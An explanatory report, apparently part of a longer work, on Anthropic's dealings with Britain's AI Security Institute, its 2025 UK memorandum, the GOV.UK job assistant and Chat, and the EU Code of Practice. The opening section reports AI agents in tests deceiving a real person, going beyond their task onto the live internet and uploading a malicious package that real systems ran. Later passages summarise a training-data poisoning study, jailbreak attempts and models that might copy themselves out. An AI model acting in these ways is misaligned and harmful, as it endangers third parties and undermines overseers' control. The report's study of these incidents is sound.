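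The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it in a secure environment. AISI found no real-world harm but wrote that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases because people were alert. Scientific American reported that AISI considered the Mythos sequence its clearest example of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

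Several features of the test limit what can be concluded from it:

- AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which would normally block dangerous requests and actions.
- It had not told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to leave real people alone.
- In some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task.
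- AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. The evidence so far was mixed.

The number of actions is also a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. Most came from one sustained line of activity, and the ten runs were not independent because some agents built on what earlier ones had left. This also makes the figures of 17 and two a weak basis for ranking Mythos 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

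But the faulty instructions cannot fully explain the conduct, since AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI stressed that the models it had tested were not commercially available in that configuration, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the vetted partners who use Mythos 5 also use it without cyber filters.

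A separate incident points to the same weakness. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests with Irregular, an outside evaluation company. In one test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The instructions had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, and it persuaded itself that everything it found was part of a simulation. AISI, by contrast, had granted internet access on purpose. Because the same model took harmful action on the live internet in two different tests, it is harder to attribute AISI's result to one badly designed test.

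At the end of August, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models. It identified two alignment faults: a tendency to explain away evidence and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, it then raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures.

### Did Anthropic's halt of cyber tests apply to AISI?

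Anthropic found the first signs of its own incidents on 23 July, two days before these AISI runs began. It wrote on 30 July that it had "stopped all cyber evaluations the same day", which, taken literally, would include AISI's. But on 31 August it described a narrower pause, which covered external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and, briefly, internal ones.

Neither post says whether the halt applied to AISI, and AISI's account of its July tests does not mention it. The narrower description, in which the pause covered only unreleased models, fits the events better, because Mythos 5 had been out since June and AISI would have been free to go on testing it. If Anthropic meant to stop every test, AISI either did not receive the instruction or was not bound by it. AISI is not known to have stopped until 28 July, when it found the problem itself and cut off internal access to the most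 capable models.

By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed external cyber evaluations on new terms. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber filters to seal the test environment off from the internet by default and to check beforehand that each task is solvable. It also asked them to tell the model explicitly what is off limits and to monitor each run as it happens. AISI fits that description, but Anthropic did not say whether AISI had agreed to the terms. AISI had announced similar changes of its own, including live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

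### Joint research

Anthropic and AISI also do research together, separately from the testing of new models. In October 2025 they published a study with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on how many malicious documents an attacker would have to slip into a model's training data to plant a hidden flaw. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

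Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The study suggests that size offers less protection than they thought. However, the planted flaw only made the models produce gibberish, and all of the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. It is uncertain whether so few documents could plant more dangerous behaviour in a model like Claude.

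AISI worked with Anthropic and other researchers to develop the methods that made its June 2026 test scenarios more realistic, and those methods depend on the private interface that Anthropic provides. This gives AISI a better test than it could build alone, but it also means AISI relies on Anthropic for some of the tools it uses to test Anthropic's models.

Anthropic has a smaller role as one of several backers of the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in July 2025 with an initial £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Other backers include Amazon's cloud business, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. The grants go to outside researchers and do not pay for AISI's tests of Claude.

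## What did the February 2025 memorandum with the UK commit each side to, and what came of it?

Peter Kyle, then science and technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the memorandum of understanding on 13 February 2025, and DSIT published it the next day. The two sides agreed to explore how AI could improve public services, continue researching AI risks together, and look for further projects in four other areas. Neither side could enforce these commitments. By late 2026, the work on public services had produced a trial assistant for job seekers, and AISI's research with Anthropic had continued. There were few public results in the other four areas.

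### The text

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has three short sections. In the first, the two sides state their shared belief in the potential of AI but make no commitments.

The second covers work that the two sides had already begun. They "are collaborating to explore" how advanced AI could improve how people find government information and use services online, with the aim of advancing good practice in the public sector. The government promises to put public needs, privacy and trust first when it develops these services, which is the only explicit promise in the text that one side makes alone.

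Under the same section, DSIT and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and to reduce those risks. The wording is firm, but it describes an existing arrangement, as AISI had tested an unreleased Claude model eight months earlier.

In the third section, the two sides "intend to deepen" their partnership by exploring four more subjects:

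- scientific research, combining Anthropic's technology with British expertise and data;
- the supply chain for advanced AI and Britain's future infrastructure;
- support for start-ups, universities and other organisations, using Anthropic's systems and tools;
- economic data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which analyses anonymised conversations with Claude to work out how people use AI across the economy.

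The memorandum ends by stating that it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements" and that it "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". The second clause is awkwardly worded, but it evidently means that DSIT remained free to buy from Anthropic, a competitor or nobody.

Neither side promised money or staff, and the memorandum sets no deadlines or targets. It has no arrangement for reporting progress and no provision for what happens if DSIT ceases to exist, as it did in July 2026. Anthropic also did not promise to give AISI any model before release, so AISI could not have used the memorandum to claim access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026 without AISI testing it first.

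The memorandum does not mention Claude, but Anthropic presented Claude in its own announcement as the model that would improve access to government services. Anthropic also wrote that the collaboration would "establish" best practices, while the two sides had agreed only to aim to advance them.

### Did the signing mark a turn away from safety?

The government announced the memorandum alongside AISI's change of name, and Meyer reported both in Fortune under a headline about Britain dropping its focus on AI safety. He described them as separate decisions but saw the institute's new mission as part of a British strategy of following President Trump. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told the summit he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

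Kyle explained the changes differently. ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* quoted him as calling them "the logical next step" in responsible AI development, which would help the economy grow. The clause on AISI follows the same reasoning, since its stated reason for reducing risks is to make AI's opportunities possible.

Anthropic was the first company to sign such a memorandum with the UK government. Five of its six subjects concern the use of AI or the industry behind it, and one concerns danger, which shows where ministers' enthusiasm lay. But the memorandum is weak evidence of a retreat from safety, because it kept the research on risks going and was never meant to set AISI's priorities.

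### Comparison with other memoranda

By March 2026 the UK government had signed AI memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the chip company Nvidia and the Canadian AI developer Cohere, according to *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). The agreements with Nvidia and OpenAI date from the summer of 2025. Anthropic signed a similar document with Australia in the spring of 2026.

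| Memorandum | Date | Main subjects | One of the more specific undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and UK | 13 February 2025 | Public services, AI risks, science, start-ups | Continue existing research with AISI |
| Nvidia and UK, on skills | 9 June 2025 | Training for students and workers | Support the government's five-year ambition on AI skills |
| Nvidia and UK, on telecoms | 9 June 2025 | University research on AI in communications networks | Nvidia intends to give researchers access to a named platform |
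| OpenAI and UK | Published 21 July 2025 | Use of AI, infrastructure, AI risks | Work with DSIT on ways to deliver its infrastructure priorities |
| Anthropic and Australia | 1 April 2026 | AI safety, economic effects, infrastructure, start-ups | Align Anthropic's Australian operations with government expectations for data centres |

The closing terms of Anthropic's memorandum are standard for DSIT. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) ends with the same two sentences. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI skills* (2025) is also non-binding, but adds that the parties will settle resources and timelines in later agreements. The lack of money and deadlines in Anthropic's memorandum is therefore little evidence of how either side viewed the partnership.

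The memoranda differ more in their subjects. OpenAI's has a whole section on infrastructure, including possible participation in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres, while Anthropic's has a single line. OpenAI and DSIT wrote that their work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, whereas Anthropic and DSIT agreed to continue what they already had. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025) is the most concrete of the British agreements, identifying the Nvidia programmes, software and training that university researchers could use. Only Anthropic's British agreement refers to the Economic Index.

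Australia's memorandum with Anthropic (Australian Government, 2026) is a fuller version of the British one. Both cover the Economic Index, supply chains, start-ups, public services and cooperation with a national AI safety institute. In the Australian memorandum, Anthropic also committed to upholding Australian laws and values, and the two sides chose four industries to study with the Index: natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The closing terms are also clearer, and rule out preferential treatment for Anthropic in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions. Like the British memorandum, the Australian one does not promise access to unreleased models and has no legal effect.

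### How the government chose Anthropic for the GOV.UK assistant

In March 2026 an MP asked whether the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had led to specific, measurable deliverables. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) named no targets. For Anthropic, he cited its work with AISI and the assistant it was developing for GOV.UK, the government's website and app.

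DSIT had begun looking for a company to build that assistant less than six weeks after the signing. Its *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a notice dated 25 March 2025, described the department's plan to add AI agents to GOV.UK. The department wanted to hear from companies that develop their own large language models. Consultancies and firms that install or license other companies' AI could take part at this stage only as partners of another bidder.

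DSIT divided the work into three phases. In the "scan" phase, officials had worked with AI companies to learn what agents could do and had asked the public what they needed. In the "pilot" phase, a company would help build and test a system. The "scale" phase, planned for 2026/27, would extend the system to everyone. Officials would decide at set points whether to continue. The partnership under the memorandum was presumably part of the scan phase, though the notice does not name the companies.

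The formal competition opened in August 2025. Ministers asked AI labs to provide specialists who would spend six to twelve months building a prototype with government staff. The state would own the product, and a national launch could follow from late 2027, according to the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), the tender notice of 18 August, set a bid deadline of 12 September, valued the contract at £0 and based the award on a technical evaluation. The contract was to run from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027.

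The winner would therefore work for free. techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), a notice from the British technology industry's trade association, called the project a 12-month "pro-bono pilot" with a clear path to a full service. techUK expected DSIT to offer paid contracts to other suppliers as the pilot developed, and acknowledged that the unpaid terms limited who could bid for the main contract. Few small firms can afford to lend engineers for a year in the hope of a national contract, as a large AI company can.

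The government announced on 27 January 2026 that it would work with Anthropic. In March, DSIT's public record of the procurement still contained only the market notice and the tender. It did not show who else had bid, how officials had scored the bids or why Anthropic had won. The contract's estimated value was below the threshold for the full procurement rules, which may explain why there was no award notice.

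Anthropic is not known to have received any payment for the pilot, but the government paid another supplier for related work. Contracts Finder (2026), the official database of public contracts, lists a £99,000 contract for cloud engineering on the "GOV.UK Agents initiative", apparently the same programme. The contract began the day Anthropic's selection was announced and ended on 31 March.

The public record contains no evidence that DSIT favoured Anthropic in the tender for the assistant, but it includes too little about the award to rule that out. Anthropic called the assistant one of the "first major outcomes" of its work with DSIT since signing the memorandum, so it had been discussing AI in public services with its future customer for months before the tender. Those discussions could have helped Anthropic win by teaching it what officials wanted. But DSIT held an open competition, and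 by then OpenAI had a memorandum too.

### What the assistant does

The assistant runs on Claude and is for people looking for a first job or returning to work. It gives career advice, helps them find training, explains what support they can get and directs them to the right service. It can remember earlier conversations, so users don't have to explain their situation again. The UK government promised in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* that using it would be optional.

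When ministers opened the competition, they described agents that would fill in forms, book appointments and, after a house move, update a driving licence and register someone with a doctor. The first version is more modest, and Anthropic's description of it includes none of those tasks. Starting with advice was a sensible way to limit the damage from mistakes, because a user can check a recommendation before acting on it, whereas an agent might send a wrong form to a government office before the user notices the mistake.

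Anthropic's engineers were to work alongside staff of the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, so that the government could eventually maintain the system without the company's engineers. The government would still not control Claude itself, and it would have to test the assistant again if it switched to another company's model.

An assistant that tailors its advice and remembers people has to handle personal information, possibly including details of unemployment, health or benefits. Anthropic promised that users would control what the assistant remembered and could opt out at any time, and that it would handle their information in line with UK data protection law. These assurances are useful, but the announcements did not specify where the assistant would store conversations, how long it would keep them, or whether Anthropic could read them or use them to train its models.

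### What happened to the pilot?

According to the January announcement, a pilot would probably begin "later this year". Seven weeks later, in a written answer of 16 March, the digital government minister said that GDS was running the pilot and that it would be "concluding soon" (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). GDS would then evaluate the idea, including its accuracy and its value to the public.

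The two statements are hard to reconcile. GDS may have moved faster than expected, or the January announcement may have referred to a larger trial with the public, while Murray meant building and testing a prototype. The second explanation fits the tender better, because DSIT had planned to start the pilot contract in October 2025. Neither the minister nor the announcement gave the number of people taking part.

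The MP's question covered user satisfaction, calls to government helplines and the accuracy of the assistant's answers, but Murray gave no figures for any of them. His reply is the last known official statement on the pilot's progress. As of late November 2026, there is no publicly known evaluation, and no publicly known decision to roll the assistant out nationwide or abandon it. The contract would have ended on 1 October under the original timetable, but DSIT had the option to extend it by six months.

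The break-up of DSIT complicated matters by putting the GDS team that ran the pilot and the officials in charge of public-sector AI strategy under different ministers.

A newer government project partly overlaps with the Anthropic assistant. In the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026), published on 20 November, ministers announced a 12-month partnership between the Liverpool City Region and the Incubator for AI, the government's team of AI engineers. From January 2027, the partners will build publicly owned tools to help people aged 16 to 24 find jobs, apprenticeships and training. Trained advisers will make the decisions about each person's support, whereas the Anthropic assistant serves job seekers directly. Ministers are therefore developing another approach to youth employment before publishing any results from the first, though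 this does not prove that they have given up on the assistant.

### Claude in GOV.UK Chat

The assistant is easily confused with GOV.UK Chat, a simpler tool that GDS built itself. Chat answers questions using guidance already published on GOV.UK and cannot deal with individual cases. It has had much clearer results than the assistant.

Chat originally used OpenAI's models. PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026) reported that Chat had since moved to Claude, and presented the assistant as a further expansion of Anthropic's work for the state. In *Electronic Government*, a House of Lords answer, Lloyd (2025) said that GDS had compared models from several suppliers on performance, security, data protection, cost and compliance with government standards. GDS gets Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers different companies'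 AI models.

GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the GOV.UK app with 641. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it was as good as published guidance, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. GDS credited the improvement to its data scientists and to better AI models. It did not give separate scores for Claude and the OpenAI models, so the figures do not show how much the change of supplier contributed.

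Users tried to jailbreak Chat 508 times during the pilots, and the safeguards stopped every attempt. Answers were slow, taking 10.7 seconds on average. In a survey after the app pilot, 73% of respondents found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied, but these percentages are rough because GDS analysed only 45 responses.

Chat became available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and GDS launched it officially on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported that more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions by then. AISI, which also tests Claude for dangers, helped check the security of the Claude-based system before release. Users are asked not to enter personal information, and Chat filters out any they provide. The job assistant cannot rely on that safeguard as much, because it needs information about its users.

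It is uncertain how much of this is due to the memorandum. Chat fits the clause on public services almost exactly, but GDS chose Claude after comparing it with other models and keeps that choice under review. Public bodies could also adopt Claude without a memorandum, as Swindon Borough Council did before the signing, when it used Claude to build a tool that turns complex documents into versions for people with learning disabilities. In early 2026 the government planned to give its software developers licences for Claude and for products from GitHub, Google and Amazon, according to *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026), a post on the Central Digital and Data Office's blog.

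### The remaining clauses

The research with AISI continued, with tests of new Claude models and a joint study of how attackers could corrupt training data. Narayan also told Parliament that, thanks to this collaboration, Anthropic and OpenAI had each fixed "dozens" of weaknesses before releasing their models, though he did not list them. The research might well have continued without the memorandum, since it had begun before the signing and both sides had reasons to keep it going.

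Anthropic works with British start-ups and a university, but this work has no clear link to the memorandum. It gives students at the London School of Economics access to Claude, and it says its UK team helps to transform businesses including the British start-ups incident.io and Wordsmith. Anthropic did not describe any of this as a result of the memorandum's clause on start-ups and universities, and it would sell software to start-ups anyway.

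The other three clauses have no publicly visible results. Neither side is known to have announced a joint scientific project or any work on supply chains under the memorandum. The government had said it would use the Economic Index to adapt its workforce and innovation strategies, but no British policy is known to have come from it. The Index would have been a limited guide because it covers only people who use Claude, whose habits may differ from those of the wider workforce. Officials may have used the data or discussed the other subjects privately, and the memorandum did not require them to disclose it if they had.

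## What does the EU Code of Practice require of Anthropic?

By signing the Code, Anthropic agreed to check its most capable models for large-scale dangers, to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to explain its reasons to the AI Office. The Code sets out this process in detail, including deadlines and the minimum contents of the required documents, but largely lets Anthropic decide how much risk is acceptable.

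### Drafting and chapters

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which started in July 2024. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part. The experts held three rounds of consultation and received over 1,600 written submissions. Andrews reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Code was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the legal deadline.

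The transparency chapter applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and centres on a standard form for describing the model. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, lists the chapter's three measures: keep the documentation up to date, provide relevant information, and protect the quality and security of the records. The information is for the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model.

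The copyright chapter also applies to every provider and covers the copyright policy that the Act requires. It does not affect Anthropic's licensing agreements with rightsholders or replace the summary of training content.

The third and longest chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. Nine of the thirteen experts wrote it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine wrote that they had expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and gave Claude 4 Opus as an example of a model it would cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account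 so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

### Writing a framework and identifying risks

Anthropic first needs a safety and security framework, a standing document that explains how it manages the risks of its models. The framework must describe when Anthropic will test models, which risk levels it uses, which safeguards each level requires and who in the company is responsible. It must also estimate when Anthropic will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

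A company with no framework must approve one within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Anthropic must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it.

The next step is to identify the systemic risks of a particular model. Samwald and colleagues specified four that every signatory must assess, however unlikely it thinks they are:

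- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model could make such attacks much easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

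Anthropic must also consider other dangers, such as major accidents, loss of privacy or concentration of power. It has more discretion over these, because a danger counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Anthropic could therefore exclude a harm that much weaker models can cause just as easily.

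In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as a way to comply with SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety, "and other regulatory requirements". In the announcement, Anthropic mentioned three of the Code's four specified risks. By July 2026 it was also listing the fourth, harmful manipulation. The match with the Code's list suggests that Anthropic also uses this framework for the EU, although it did not mention the Code in either description.

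### Testing the model and deciding whether to release it

For each risk, Anthropic has to gather background information, test the model, work out how harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The rules on testing are more demanding. Anthropic's testers must bring out at least as much of the model's capability as a likely attacker could, and must guard against the model deliberately performing badly. Where appropriate, they should have a version with the fewest safeguards and be able to read the model's reasoning. Samwald and colleagues considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and test methods. AISI wants much the same access but depends on companies to grant it voluntarily.

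Anthropic then compares the results with its own criteria. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model does not reach. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability or the safeguards fail.

Anthropic can release a model, or continue developing and using it, only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take whatever steps are needed to make them acceptable, such as keeping the model off the market, restricting it or recalling it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

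The Code does not define acceptable risk, so two companies could get identical test results, make opposite decisions and both comply. But Anthropic has to justify its criteria in the framework and its decision in a report, and the AI Office can read both documents.

### Safeguards and security

Anthropic can choose its safeguards against misuse. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and limiting early access to vetted users. The safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaks and similar attacks.

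Security measures protect the model from theft. At a minimum, Anthropic must plan for dishonest insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. AI models also count as possible insiders, because a model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

The chapter lists protections such as encryption, background checks and a register of every device that stores the model's parameters. Anthropic can replace many of them with alternatives that achieve the same purpose. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

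### Reports and outside evaluators

Before a new model goes on the EU market, Anthropic must write a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time of release. The report describes the model, its test results and its safeguards, and explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. It also includes:

- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
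- the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins;
- an outline of how Anthropic plans to develop the model over the next six months.

Anthropic can redact the report only where national security laws require it, so American law could limit what European officials see. Anthropic can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The AI Office might then receive most of the evidence three weeks after customers start using the model.

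Anthropic must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To meet the last condition, the model must create no materially new danger, score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences or minor gains that add no material risk), and have no known feature likely to make it more dangerous.

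Under the same exception, Anthropic does not need outside evaluators to test the model. Otherwise, it must appoint qualified evaluators who do not depend on it financially or managerially, and give them adequate access and time. If it searches early and still finds nobody suitable, it can go ahead without them, but it must take the added uncertainty into account.

The evaluators do not have to be public bodies or European. AISI could probably qualify, but Anthropic could also use other testers to meet this requirement. Releasing Mythos 5.1 without a prior AISI test therefore did not in itself breach the Code.

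The Code of Practice also requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release for continued monitoring. Anthropic may not retaliate against evaluators for their findings if they follow basic rules of conduct, and it normally can't delay publication of those findings by more than 30 business days.

### Serious incidents

Anthropic must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day Anthropic becomes aware that its model was involved. Anthropic must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model contributed.

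| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or its escape | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Under the Code, Anthropic may miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must then send a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

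### A hypothetical Claude release

Suppose Anthropic develops a Claude model that is better at hacking than its predecessors and wants to sell it in Europe. Anthropic notifies the Commission that the model poses systemic risk. Early tests show the model has reached the highest cyber level in Anthropic's framework. Because there must always be a level above the current model, Anthropic adds one and decides which safeguards that level would require.

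Because of its hacking scores, the model doesn't qualify for the exception for similarly safe models, so Anthropic appoints outside evaluators. In their third week, they find a jailbreak that gets past the cyber filters. Anthropic concludes the risk is not yet acceptable, improves the filters and repeats the assessment. The evaluators can still sometimes get the model to help with simple attacks, but not with long ones. Anthropic decides this risk is acceptable and launches the model. Ten weeks later, Anthropic learns that criminals have used the model to break into a hospital's network.

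| Stage | What the AI Office receives | What the public sees | What Anthropic judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| New level in the framework | Full new version within 5 business days of approval | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Where the level begins and what safeguards it needs |
| Identifying and analysing risks | Results later, in the Model Report | Nothing required at this stage | Which further risks are systemic, and how likely and severe each risk is |
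| Outside evaluation | Any available evaluators' reports, with the Model Report | Whatever the evaluators publish | Which qualified evaluators to use |
| New filters and decision to release | Explanation later, in the Model Report | Nothing required at this stage | Whether the filters are strong enough and the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Launch | Model Report, or an interim version first | Summary, on the same condition as for the framework | What to leave out of the summary for safety or commercial reasons |
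| Hospital break-in | First report within 5 days, or 2 if it causes serious and irreversible disruption | Nothing required | Whether the model was probably involved, and how serious the harm is |
| Six months after launch | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | Updated summary, on the same condition | Whether the model has changed enough to need one |

The public would probably see more than this minimum at launch, because Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The AI Office would know about the model in advance but might not see the test results until launch day or later. Anthropic wouldn't need the Office's approval to release the model.

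The AI Office also needs experts to check such technical reports. In their statement, the nine drafters called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They recommended AISI's methods of recruiting specialists, pointing out that AISI "does not even have regulation to enforce".

### Legal effect

Anthropic's legal duties come from the AI Act, and the Code is one way to meet them. By signing, a provider signals that it intends to follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). In return, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the provider follows the Code, so Anthropic knows in advance what officials will check.

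The AI Office also promised signatories leniency for the first year, until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. During that year, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and would help it comply fully.

Signing the Code of Practice does not give Anthropic immunity or prove that it complies with the Act. The Code states in its objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore find Anthropic in breach of the Act even if it accepted that the company had followed every step of the Code.

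The European Commission also says that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. If Anthropic missed the five-day deadline for reporting a cyber breach, for example, the legal question would presumably be whether it had broken the Act's more general duty to report serious incidents. The missed deadline would count against Anthropic because it had accepted five days as a reasonable limit.

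A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act, including notifying the Commission about models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it may use other appropriate methods to meet them. It could even copy most of the Code, but it would have to show that its methods were adequate.

Anthropic has more time to bring older models into line with the Act. The deadline is 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Claude 4 Opus.

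### Comparison with the Responsible Scaling Policy

When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it presented the Code's frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The two had a lot in common, as both tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy in 2023 also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

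Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while less careful competitors carried on, those competitors would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

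Anthropic kept some of its promises. It still plans to maintain its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do. It also adopted commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

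| | Code of Practice | Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary way to meet duties under the AI Act | Anthropic's voluntary policy |
| Who revises it | AI Office reviews it at least every two years | Anthropic, at any time |
| Main dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
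| Decision to proceed | Only if Anthropic finds the risks acceptable | Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Competitors' behaviour | No stated exception | Some commitments depend on what competitors do |
| Reports | Model Report to the AI Office for each new model, with few redactions | Public Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions |
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Anthropic aims to have outside experts review its Risk Reports |
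| Models used only inside Anthropic | Model Report tied to release on the EU market | Risk Report covers those that pose significant extra risks |

On paper, the Code holds Anthropic to a commitment that its own policy no longer includes. Anthropic agreed not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and the Code makes no exception for a company that fears falling behind its competitors. If Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, it would have to restrict the model or hold it back.

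But the Code is weaker than the old pledge in one respect, because Anthropic decides what counts as acceptable. It might argue, for example, that a new model adds little danger because others on the market can already do the same things. The Code lets companies consider other models' capabilities and does not rule out this argument, though Anthropic would have to put it in writing for the AI Office. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine Anthropic for breaking the rule on when to proceed, since the Commission says the Code goes no further than the Act. Anthropic could also leave the Code, but it would still be bound by the Act.

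The Code's more specific requirements leave less room for interpretation. The AI Office can easily check whether Anthropic delivered a report on time, used an independent evaluator or assessed the risk of manipulation. Anthropic's policy does not include manipulation or cyber-attacks among its main thresholds. Anthropic revised that policy four more times between April and July 2026, but those revisions could not change its commitments under the Code. It plans to use separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

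## Why did Anthropic sign the Code when Meta refused?

Anthropic said it was signing because the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. It also had practical reasons, since it already did much of what the Code requires and could expect easier dealings with the AI Office. Meta's refusal was the more unusual decision, because most other large developers signed, including two that criticised the Code as they did so. Meta's practice of releasing models for anyone to download probably explains more of the difference than the two companies' attitudes to safety.

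### From publication to the first list of signatories

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Mistral AI, a French developer, was the first leading company to commit to it, and OpenAI followed on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that Mistral had recently joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act by two years.

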